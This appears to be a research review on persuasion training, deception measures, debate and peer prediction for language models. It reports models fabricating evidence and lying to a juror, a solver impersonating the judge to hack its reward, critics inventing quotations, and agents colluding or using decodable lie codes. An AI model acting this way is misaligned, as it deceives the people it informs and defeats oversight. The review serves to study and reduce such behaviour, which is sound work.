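Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror to see which tactics go with larger belief shifts. In some games, the prosecutor had instructions to use only one tactic. The researchers adjusted for the strength of each case, the model and the prompt. For example, if the juror usually ends at 80% in a strong case and 40% in a weak one, ending at 60% counts as a good result only in the weak case.

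Misrepresenting evidence, telling the juror what to believe and inventing evidence were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief. They also increased the most in training. But some acceptable tactics, including logical argument, were also associated with high belief, so honest persuasion could earn reward. The reward did not favor it over dishonest persuasion.

These correlations may partly reflect reverse causation. In one game, Qwen3-8B told the juror that the probability of guilt was at least 98% when the juror already put it at 92%. A prosecutor that is winning may be more likely to make such claims.

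### Lies and unrecognised inventions

An invented claim is a lie only if the speaker believes it to be false. Wei and colleagues therefore tested whether the prosecutors could recognise their own inventions. They collected 100 fabricated claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training. They then showed the claims to each version of the model, along with the evidence list, and asked whether they were accurate. They asked this outside the trial and also in the middle of it, where a judge interrupted the prosecutor and required a truthful answer. There were three main results:

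- Claims invented later in training were easier for any given version of the model to recognise as false, so the inventions had become more blatant.
- Later versions of the model accepted more of the same false claims as true.
- Both models made more mistakes in the middle of a trial than outside it.

The researchers conclude that some fabrication is hallucination, in which the model doesn't realise the evidence is invented. The test supports this, but every claim in it was false, so a model that had merely become more inclined to answer "true" would also have done worse. A prosecutor that accepts its own forged evidence during a trial may also know that the evidence is false and be continuing to lie about it.

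The models' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Before its last turn in a forgery case, Qwen3-8B named evidence that would remove any remaining doubt, including a handwriting expert, a bank record and a witness. It gave these items numbers that weren't on the evidence list, then presented most of them to the juror. This looks like deliberate invention, although the model never describes the items as false in its reasoning.

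### Instructions, demonstrations and penalties

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies with the stubborn juror. The simplest was to put definitions of all 42 tactics in the prompt and forbid the 11 misaligned ones. They also fine-tuned the prosecutors on 614 games in which the auditing model had found no misaligned tactics. These games came either from the prosecutor's own original model or from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. Finally, they trained for 200 steps with a reward penalty of 0.3 for each misaligned tactic in a game.

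| Remedy | When measured | Change in misaligned tactics, Qwen3-4B | Change in misaligned tactics, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Before RL | −6.2% | −13.8% |
| Instructions and the model's own clean demonstrations | Before RL | −19.2% | −27.2% |
| Instructions and GPT-5.4-mini's clean demonstrations | Before RL | −45.1% | −16.4% |
| Instructions and penalty | After RL | −56.7% | −55.3% |
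| Instructions, GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and penalty | After RL | −72.1% | −60.5% |

Without a penalty, the benefits of instructions and demonstrations faded as the prosecutors were rewarded for shifting the listener's beliefs. The models trained on GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations kept some of their advantage but also went back to misaligned tactics. In one game, a prosecutor with the instructions in its prompt wrote that it would make no false claims, then presented an invented letter as its decisive evidence.

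The penalty worked better because it changed what the prosecutor gained by cheating, but it also made the prosecutors less persuasive. The shifts they caused in the listener's beliefs grew by only about a quarter during training, compared with 76% for Qwen3-4B and 132% for Qwen3-8B under the original reward. Adding GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations raised the growth to 31% for Qwen3-4B and 48.5% for Qwen3-8B. The resulting balance between persuasion and misconduct was similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

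The penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, which may be partly because of its design. If an honest argument shifts the juror's belief by 0.5 and a forged confession shifts it by 0.86, the forger still earns 0.56 after the penalty of 0.3, more than the honest prosecutor. More forgeries in the same game add no further penalty, because it depends on whether the prosecutor invented evidence, not on how often.

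On the theft case, a prosecutor trained with GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations and the penalty brought the juror to 82% in two turns without forging a confession. But in those turns it never mentioned that Ackerman's wife had testified that she carried the bag into the front room herself. The penalty gave it no reason to mention this testimony, even though it might have supported the defence's claim of a misunderstanding.

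### Why detection training changed little

Prosecutors may invent evidence partly because they don't recognise it as invented. To test this, Wei and colleagues trained them to recognise it, using 481 examples each of fabricated claims, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and accurate paraphrases. The prosecutors learned to tell true from false almost perfectly, but used about as many misaligned tactics as before.

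The extra training rewarded the prosecutor for answering a question about a claim, but it didn't change the reward for making the claim in court, where a forged confession could still raise the juror's belief. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned tactics but didn't much improve the prosecutor's ability to recognise fabrications. Detection training alone may even make a speaker less honest, because a false claim that would have been a mistake becomes a lie once the speaker can tell it is false.

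### One model as juror and auditor

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was both the juror and the auditor that identified misaligned tactics, applied the penalty and scored the final results. As the auditor, it had access to the evidence list, so it could detect forgeries it had accepted as the juror. But a prosecutor trained with the penalty might also learn to mislead in ways this auditor doesn't detect, in which case misconduct would appear to fall more than it did.

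The researchers had doctoral students review the auditor's verdicts on 30 games, including some played by prosecutors trained with the penalty. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, but the sample was small and they saw the auditor's answers before giving their own. The auditor had instructions to count a claim as fabricated only if it contained a specific new fact, such as a document, date or named person, and to leave out doubtful cases. The count of six fabrications per game is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

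The trade-offs between persuasion and misconduct were similar when a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, was the juror, so the results don't depend on the quirks of one listener. But all the jurors were models, which are poor substitutes for people. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgments of whether an argument would change someone's mind with whether real people changed theirs, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Human jurors might therefore be swayed less by invented experts, or more by invented tragedies.

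Training with a variety of listeners doesn't solve the problem, because under this reward it teaches the speaker to persuade more kinds of listener, whether or not its claims are true. In the ShapeWorld experiments, training with a group of listeners discouraged messages that exploited the quirks of any one of them. But *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, also the source of the Old Bailey games, trained speakers for belief shift against listeners that react to evidence in different ways. The speakers became more persuasive with almost every type of listener, and three small models surpassed GPT-5-mini.

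### Rewarding beliefs that move towards the truth

A reward can also depend on whether the listener's beliefs become more accurate. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) proposed a measure of this in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*. They also created the house and nutrition conversations that Wei and colleagues later used as tests.

Their theoretical listener naively assumes that anything the speaker states is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Suppose ε is 5% and a seller says that a house has a garage. A buyer who thought this 50% likely now thinks it 95% likely, and a buyer who thought it 10% likely goes up to 68%. In the experiments, a language model estimates the listener's beliefs from the conversation.

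The measure, called belief misalignment, is:

(distance from the truth after the conversation − distance before) ÷ number of messages from the speaker

The researchers calculate the distance by adding up the gaps between the listener's belief and the truth for each fact, counting true as 1 and false as 0. In one of their examples, a house is big, is in a quiet area and has a backyard, but has no garage or basement. The buyer starts out believing it has all five features, so the distance is 2. An honest seller corrects both false beliefs by the third update, for a score of (0 − 2)/3, or −0.67. An older measure only adds up how much the buyer's beliefs changed, so this seller scores as fairly deceptive under it.

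The new measure can also detect a speaker who misleads without lying. In another example, a customer wants a light laptop with a touchscreen and a long battery life, but the one on offer has none of these features. When the customer asks about the screen, the support agent praises its "responsive panel" and "fluid workflow". Measures that look for deceptive statements detected no deception, but the customer ends up believing that the laptop has all three features, so three out of five beliefs are wrong.

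Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations. Their ratings correlated at 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with the older measure, and 0.58 to 0.67 with measures that judge each statement separately.

Abdulhai and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B as the house seller, with a penalty for belief misalignment. The table also includes a version trained only for task success and one fine-tuned on filtered conversations. Scores range from 0 to 1.

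| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained by RL to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The model trained by RL scored 77.6% lower on misalignment than the instruction-tuned one, but its task reward was also lower. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations achieved more than half of that reduction with almost no loss of task reward, so it may be the better choice for a developer who needs both low misalignment and high task reward. Telling a model to be truthful was unreliable. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's misalignment from 0.42 to 0.30 but raised Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's from 0.68 to 0.75.

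These scores don't measure how often the sellers deceived buyers. In the house task, scores mostly ran from −1 to 0.5 before the researchers rescaled them. If the rescaling was linear, a seller who left the buyer's beliefs as accurate as before would score about 0.67. Most of the sellers in the study would then have left buyers better informed on balance, and the trained seller would have corrected more of the buyers' mistakes.

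### Where the two rewards disagree

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that a house has a garage, and the seller's answer changes this to 95% or 5%. The table compares two rewards for the seller. The first increases with the buyer's belief that the house has a garage, and the second increases as the answer moves the buyer closer to the truth.

| Truth and statement | Reward for belief shift | Reward for accuracy |
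|---|---|---|
| Has a garage, seller says yes | +0.45 | +0.45 |
| No garage, seller says yes | +0.45 | −0.45 |
| No garage, seller says no | −0.45 | +0.45 |

The two rewards agree when the claim is true and conflict when it is false. As with the logarithmic reward, the researcher needs to know whether the claim is true to calculate the reward for accuracy.

Abdulhai and colleagues' measure has a weakness when used to train calibration, because its distance isn't a proper scoring rule. If a speaker is 60% sure of a claim and leaves the listener 60% sure too, the expected distance from the truth is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.48. If the speaker makes the listener certain, the expected distance falls to 0.40, so the speaker does better by hiding its doubt. This doesn't matter in their experiments, where the seller knows every fact about the house. For a speaker that may be wrong, a logarithmic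 score would be safer.

The measure also doesn't penalize leaving an existing mistake uncorrected. In one of the paper's examples, a donor falsely believed from the start that a charity had already helped 100 children. The charity worker never corrected this, which the researchers cite as deception by omission. But the belief was as wrong at the end as at the beginning, so it added nothing to the score.

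### Training the listener to resist and to accept

Another way to discourage misleading arguments, besides changing the speaker's reward, is to train the listener to reject them. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) tested nine models on multiple-choice questions before and after three turns of argument. GPT-4o, an older model, initially answered 56% of a set of hard knowledge and reasoning questions correctly. Arguments for the right answers raised its accuracy to 94%, while arguments for wrong ones lowered it to 27%.

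GPT-4o was easier to persuade of right answers than wrong ones. It gave up 85% of its wrong answers when the arguments favoured the right ones, but only 51% of its right answers when they favoured wrong ones. It did better by listening to a speaker than by ignoring it only if at least 43% of the speaker's arguments supported the right answer.

A listener trained only to resist persuasion would also reject useful corrections, while one trained only to accept good arguments may become more gullible. Persuasion-balanced training therefore teaches the listener both to keep right answers under pressure and to give up wrong ones when it hears a better argument.

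Many researchers still focus on resistance to persuasion. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) tested six models and tried training them to recognise persuasive tactics while keeping their correct answers. GPT-4o-mini reached 98.6% robustness and Mistral 7B improved from 35.7% to 79.3%, but Llama models remained below 14% even after training on their own failures. A model trained this way gets no practice at accepting corrections, so a high score doesn't show that it can tell good arguments from bad ones.

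Even a well-balanced listener can only judge what it can check. A juror who knows when surveillance cameras were invented can reject the video from the public house, but the forged confession looks like any other evidence. To catch the forgery, the juror would need to see the evidence list or hear from an opposing speaker who had read it.

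## Debate between two speakers before a judge

Debate adds a second speaker, usually a copy of the same model, who argues against the first before a listener called the judge. Each speaker is still rewarded only for persuading the judge. If the judge gives the first speaker's answer a 70% chance of being right, that speaker earns 0.7 and its opponent earns 0.3, whichever answer is true. But each speaker can now gain by exposing the other's errors.

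How much this discourages lying depends on how often the opponent exposes lies. Suppose an honest argument leaves the judge 60% convinced. A forged confession raises this to 90% if nobody challenges it, but lowers it to 20% if the opponent exposes it. Forgery is then more convincing on average than honesty whenever the chance of exposure is below 43%. That chance was close to zero for the Old Bailey prosecutors, who had no opponent.

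### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training models on this game. Its central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a speaker that can choose its answer does best to choose a true one and defend it honestly.

The speakers narrow their dispute to something the judge can check, so the judge doesn't have to be able to find the answer. Suppose a speaker claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The speaker must also say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is false, at least one of these counts is false too, and the opponent points to a false one. The speaker then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions, they are arguing over a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

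The argument depends on several conditions:

- The opponent has to be able to find the flaw.
- The judge has to decide the final point correctly, even if the right verdict contradicts what it believed before.
- The speakers can't fake the evidence. Irving and colleagues note that a debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody reveals the coin.
- Training has to find the honest strategy, which may be best in theory but hard to learn.

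Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge, a small network, saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a false digit at the start. The players couldn't lie about the pixels, so this was an easy test of honesty, but the drop shows why a speaker shouldn't be free to change its answer.

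### Persuasive debaters and hidden stories

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate in ordinary language, using questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. A tool marked quotations as verified if they exactly matched the text.

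As a control, the researchers used consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. Debate and consultancy both had three rounds and the same total word limit. To make the speakers more persuasive without needing the correct answers, the researchers sampled 16 versions of each argument and had GPT-4-Turbo pick the one most likely to convince the judge.

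| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Debate also made people's confidence more useful. People gave judgments with at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

The most important result is that judges became more accurate as speakers became more persuasive in debate, but less accurate in consultancy. Khan and colleagues ranked 20 debaters in a tournament by how often they won. Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the better ones, so judges were more accurate when two strong debaters faced each other than when two weak ones did. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants most when they were defending wrong answers.

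Persuasiveness can therefore favour the truth when both sides have an advocate. But accuracy fell in both formats without the quotation tool, because speakers defending wrong answers could lie more easily. An opponent can deny that a passage exists, but a judge who can't see the story then can't check which speaker is right.

Debate also depends on how well the debater with the right answer argues. People chose wrongly in 12% of debates. In 67% of those cases, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, and in 26% it had failed to respond properly to its opponent. In consultancy, people chose wrongly 22% of the time, and in 74% of those cases they had failed to get the crucial evidence out of a consultant defending the wrong answer.

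These results show that debate helps a judge find the truth, but not that it makes the speakers honest. The researchers assigned the answers, so one debater in every pair had to defend a false one. That debater did best by misleading the judge.

### Training debaters by self-play

Khan and colleagues only selected among arguments that existing models could write. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the speakers. They again used hidden stories from QuALITY, with Llama3-8B as the speaker and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The speaker debated a copy of itself over two turns. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from each to see which left the judge more confident in the speaker's side. They trained the speaker on these results with a form of preference optimisation,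 again without using correct answers. They trained a consultant in a similar way.

Both speakers became more persuasive. Training the debater raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, but training the consultant made no clear difference. Khan and colleagues had found that better consultants made the judge less accurate, and the results may differ because the studies used different judges. Before the experiment, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned it on human judgments to make it agree less often.

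The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before training. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters' gains also carried over to an untrained GPT-4o judge that was held out of training. Their win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which had apparently learned more tricks that worked only on the training judge.

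Arnesen and colleagues also tested which part of a debate helps the judge. The accuracies below are averages over versions of the speakers from different stages of training.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then combined | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Most of the nine-point gain came from the judge hearing a case for each answer, made by consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Single-turn debates, in which nobody could reply, helped the judge as much as two-turn debates. Refutation, which is central to Irving and colleagues' argument, therefore seems to have contributed little. The models were small and often replied only by accusing the other side of misreading a quotation.

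### Judges who lack skill

A judge who can recognise a decisive quotation from a story they haven't read may still miss a decisive argument about a subject they don't understand. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites earlier experiments in which the debaters had no extra information and debate was not significantly better than asking the weaker model the question directly.

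Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that with newer models, debate beat consultancy on code, logic and maths, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that level when judging Opus 4.6, for example. According to a summary of this work by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters also had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

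Carro and colleagues ran their own test of debate on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a false belief about the subject.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
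|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

All these changes except Claude Sonnet 4's were statistically significant. Consultancy slightly lowered people's accuracy, from 51% to 49%. Debate made people more accurate, but they were still wrong about two times in five. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65%.

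The three model judges already knew most of the answers. For such a judge, a capable advocate for the false statement may do more harm than the advocate for the true one does good. Claude Sonnet 4 also showed the bias that Irving and colleagues feared in people. When the researchers instructed it to hold a false belief about the subject, it was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after, even though one speaker had argued against that belief.

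### Training a solver against a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that an opponent improves a trained speaker. The speaker, Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved competition-style maths problems. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not updated during training. It voted eight times on whether each answer was right, and the speaker's reward was the share of votes in its favour. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

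This game doesn't assign the speaker a false answer, so it is closer to Irving and colleagues' proposal than the story debates are. In the debate version, the same model also plays a critic that argues against the solution and earns the remaining share of the votes.

Without a critic, the speaker's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The speaker learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic into its solutions, and was doing so about 90% of the time less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, the researchers didn't see this behaviour late in training, and the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before.

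| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain is small. Accuracy also stayed near its peak when a critic was present, which matters more because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Two other changes, having the judge compare pairs of solutions and making the speaker write in numbered steps, each did worse than the judge alone.

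The critic didn't become honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often did so early in training, but later it rarely conceded and instead complained about skipped steps or ambiguous wording in the problem. The reward explains this change, because confirming a correct solution might give the solver all eight votes and the critic nothing, whereas a quibble that wins one vote gives the critic a reward of 0.125. As with the sneaky prover, the same weights play both roles, so the model that gives the answers is also trained to criticise unfairly.

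The judge also favoured longer critiques. In early runs with no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. They think exploiting the judge is the likely default result of debate training without such restrictions. They also cite concurrent work in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to defeat correct solutions with spurious objections.

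When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply brought the judge's accuracy almost back to the stronger judge's level, though the replies relied on capital letters and accusations as well as maths.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried a fairer reward for the critic. They used the correct answers to reward it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, whether that meant supporting or opposing the solution. The critic improved only slowly. When they rewarded it just for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so reasonably well, so its trouble lay in convincing this judge.

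### Arguments too long to check

Sometimes the opponent can't find the error either. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes obfuscated arguments, a problem Beth Barnes raised in 2020. A dishonest speaker breaks its claim into smaller ones and hides the flaw in a step that is easy to write but extremely hard to refute. For example, it might make a simple arithmetic problem depend on whether some enormous number is prime. The opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to show which step is wrong.

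Prover-estimator debate is a proposed remedy in which the opponent, now called the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then chooses the claim where it thinks the estimator is most mistaken. They break that claim down the same way, until they reach one that a trusted checker can decide. In theory, an honest prover gains and a dishonest one loses, provided the estimator is well calibrated and small errors in its probabilities don't overturn the conclusion.

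Guan and Hou trained models to play this game on QuALITY, with a Brier score as the estimator's reward, but the method failed. Either the provers exploited the estimator's weaknesses or the debates stopped conveying anything useful. They blame a mismatch between the theory and the way models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. But they used models with only about a billion parameters and updated the prover at most 20 times, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

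*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests asking judges for probabilities, so that they can express low confidence when a debate becomes confusing. This protects the judge from being confidently wrong, but it doesn't remove the speaker's incentive to confuse. For example, a speaker that would end with 10% of the judge's belief if its opponent exposed its false claim could get 50% by making the debate impossible to follow. If the speaker could choose its answer, it would do better still with a true claim that it could prove, but if the truth also takes too long to prove, it gains no more by being honest than by confusing the judge.

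Irving and colleagues propose that the judge reward a speaker for admitting that a question can't be settled, if the speaker can justify this against an opponent who disagrees. They also suggest that speakers state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the speaker was overconfident about it. This would give speakers a reason to express doubt accurately. The speakers that Khan, Arnesen, Kenton and their colleagues studied had no such reason, because they had to defend an answer and could only lose votes by admitting that it might be wrong.

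## Peer prediction and honesty rewards without correct answers

Debate can train speakers when the correct answers aren't known, but it needs a judge who isn't easily persuaded of wrong ones. Peer prediction rewards a speaker when its answer helps someone predict what another speaker will say about the same question, so nobody has to decide whether the answer is right.

### Paying for a forecast instead of agreement

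*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction for reviews of products, restaurants and grant proposals, which often have no correct rating to check against. Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other discourages them from reporting unusual experiences.

In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or poor. Raters like a good product 85% of the time and a poor one 45% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a rater who disliked the product should suspect that it is poor but still expect a 54% chance that the next rater will like it. A rater paid for agreeing with the next rater would therefore claim to have liked it.

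Miller and colleagues' system instead turns each report into a forecast of another rater's report. If the first rater reports disliking the product, the forecast is a 54% chance that the other rater likes it. If the first rater reports liking it, the forecast is 71%. The payment is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what the other rater actually reported. For the rater who disliked the product, the average payments are:

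Honest report: 0.54 × ln(0.54) + 0.46 × ln(0.46) = −0.69

False report: 0.54 × ln(0.71) + 0.46 × ln(0.29) = −0.75

Honesty pays better because a rater's expected logarithmic score is highest for the forecast they believe, and only a truthful report produces that forecast. The system can add a constant to every payment so that nobody loses money. But the calculation assumes the other rater is honest. The system also needs figures for how common good products are and how often users like each kind, which it might estimate from past ratings.

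### Source, target and expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted the method to language models, with a model making the forecasts. It has three roles:

- The source answers a question and earns the score. It is the speaker in this game.
- The target answers the same question independently.
- The expert, which can be much weaker than the other two, predicts the target's answer. It is the listener.

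The source's score is:

ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

The first term is Band and colleagues' reward with the target's answer in place of the correct one, so the method needs no ground-truth labels. The second term removes credit for anything the expert could have predicted without the source. Participants take turns as source and target, and each participant's score is an average over these pairings.

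To obtain the probabilities, the researchers give the expert a prompt about two students, Alice and Bob. It contains three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with Alice's answer. The researchers calculate the probability the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer, including all of his reasoning. They repeat this with a prompt that leaves Alice out.

Qiu and colleagues explained the intuition in a talk, using a puzzle from the 1982 SAT. How many times does a circle turn when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius? The correct answer is 4, but 3 seems obvious, and even the person who set the question got it wrong. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can often guess that others will say 3, while someone who believes it is 3 is unlikely to predict that anyone will say 4. Better-informed people can therefore predict the less informed more easily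 than the other way round.

### An honest, a deceptive and an empty answer

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the expert initially gives the target a 50% chance of choosing each. The expert has learned that the target agrees with an honest source 80% of the time. The source believes the answer is A, so it expects the target to say A with 80% probability.

| Source's answer | Expert's probability that the target says A | Score if the target says A | Score if the target says B | Average score |
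|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: "A" | 80% | +0.47 | −0.92 | +0.19 |
| Deceptive: "B" | 20% | −0.92 | +0.47 | −0.64 |
| Empty: "It's hard to say" | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The source does best by saying what it believes. If it doesn't know the answer and thinks the target is equally likely to say A or B, claiming A would earn −0.22 on average, so it does better to admit its doubt. In principle, the reward encourages the source to express doubt as well as to be truthful, as long as the expert understands the doubt. Qiu and colleagues tested accuracy and resistance to deception, but not calibration.

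### Lies that an expert can decode

The table assumes that the expert trusts the source. If the source instead always says the opposite of what it believes, and the expert notices, the expert gives A an 80% chance when the source says B. The lying source then earns 0.19 on average, as much as an honest one. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, the expert has some chance of noticing such a pattern from the three earlier questions in the prompt.

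Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, treat peer prediction as payment for mutual information, which measures how much one person's answer reveals about another's. The score can't distinguish honest answers from answers that swap "good" and "bad" every time, because the swap leaves the mutual information unchanged. They prove that, in certain settings, no truthful payment scheme can pay honesty more than this kind of relabelling unless it uses prior knowledge of how the answers are distributed.

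Most lies can't be decoded so fully. Suppose there are four equally likely options and the target is always right. An honest source raises the expert's probability for the target's answer from 25% to 100%, which earns 1.39. If the source instead names a wrong option at random, an expert that has learned this can rule out only that option, so the probability rises to 33% and the source earns 0.29. But if the source always names the option listed after the right one, the expert can learn to recover the right answer every time, and the source earns 1.39, as much as an honest source.

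This last source has a private code, like the networks in reference games. The source gains reward from the code only if the expert learns it, so the risk would be greater if developers trained the source and expert together. Qiu and colleagues kept the expert fixed and list training all three roles together as future work.

### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem, which builds on earlier work by Schoenebeck and Yu, assumes that each participant privately has an answer in mind. It also assumes a shared prior, meaning that participants and experts all agree on how likely each combination of private answers is. The experts earn logarithmic scores for their forecasts. Under these conditions, it is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium for everyone to be honest, so no participant or expert can expect to gain by changing its behaviour while the others stay honest. The theorem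 also shows that no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher average payoff.

A source that lies to an expert expecting honesty makes the expert's forecast differ from the source's own. The source's average loss from lying is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two forecasts, which is never negative. The proof of the second claim uses the fact that altering an answer can't increase its mutual information with other answers. But the mutual information can stay the same, so a decodable lie can score as well as an honest answer.

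Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior the biggest barrier to using the method in practice. A source that thinks the expert is misjudging the target could distort its answer to bring the expert's forecast closer to its own. Miller and colleagues recognised this problem among human raters and suggested letting them report their prior beliefs separately, preferably before they see the product.

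The second theorem relies on large and diverse pools instead. It lets priors differ, as long as those of the n participants and m experts are independent draws from the same population. It also averages the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm, as the ShapeWorld ensemble did with its listeners. With probability 1 − δ, nobody can then expect to gain more than ε by lying alone, provided that:

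m and n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀) ÷ ε + |A| ÷ δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers. I₀ limits how informative one participant's answer can be about another's, and L₀ limits how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ. Both limits are on a logarithmic scale.

The formula can require very large pools. If there are four options and everyone always gives each at least a 1% chance, I₀ and L₀ can each be as high as about 4.6. For ε of 0.1 and δ of 5%, the formula then gives about 7,500 participants and 7,500 experts. Smaller pools might also work, since the theorem only proves that this many are enough. But the training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem doesn't explain its success.

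Training also may not lead models to an equilibrium. Feng, Yu and Chen, in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, point out that the usual guarantees assume agents reason by Bayes' rule, which agents that learn from experience may not do.

### Other equilibria and collusion

A game with an honest equilibrium can also have others. If every participant always answers "A", the expert can predict the target without help. Everyone then scores zero, and nobody can score higher by changing only their own answers. *Incentivizing evaluation with peer prediction and limited access to ground truth* warns of equilibria in which people avoid careful evaluation and so provide no useful information. Participants at least score lower in these equilibria than in the honest one.

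Collusion can score higher than honesty. If the participants answer A whenever the question has an even number of words and B otherwise, their answers always match. An expert that has noticed the matches but not the rule will raise its probability for the other participant's answer from 50% to almost 100% after reading the source's answer, for a score of about 0.69. The honest source in the earlier example averaged 0.19. The first theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only participants whose reports depend solely on the answer they privately have in mind, not on a shared rule.

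Models may also collude without planning to. *PROVE* (2026) studies language-model agents that decide whether to accept each other's work. In its simplified game, accepting work without evidence earns 1 if the work is right and loses 1 + λ if it is wrong, where λ is a penalty for harm. Rejecting the work loses 1 if it is right and earns 1 if it is wrong. Accepting has the higher expected reward when the chance that the work is right is above (2 + λ) ÷ (4 + λ). That threshold is 50% with no penalty and 80% when λ is 6. If their peers are usually right, agents that learn from this feedback drift towards accepting work without checking it.

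Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only lies by one participant at a time. The researchers therefore tested four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, telling one, two or three of them to deceive. The table shows which group earned higher scores.

| Expert | One deceiver | Two deceivers | Three deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Honest | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| SmolLM-360M | Honest | Honest | Mixed results |

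With the smaller expert, the researchers also compared each participant's score with what it would have earned if it alone had switched to deception. Honesty generally earned a higher score by this measure, even when three of the four participants were deceptive.

That result fits the theorem, but Qiu and colleagues' training method compares answers from different participants. It pairs the highest-scoring answer to a question with the lowest-scoring one and trains the speaker to favor the higher-scoring answer. If Mistral-7B were the expert and half the participants were deceptive, many of these pairs would train the speaker to deceive.

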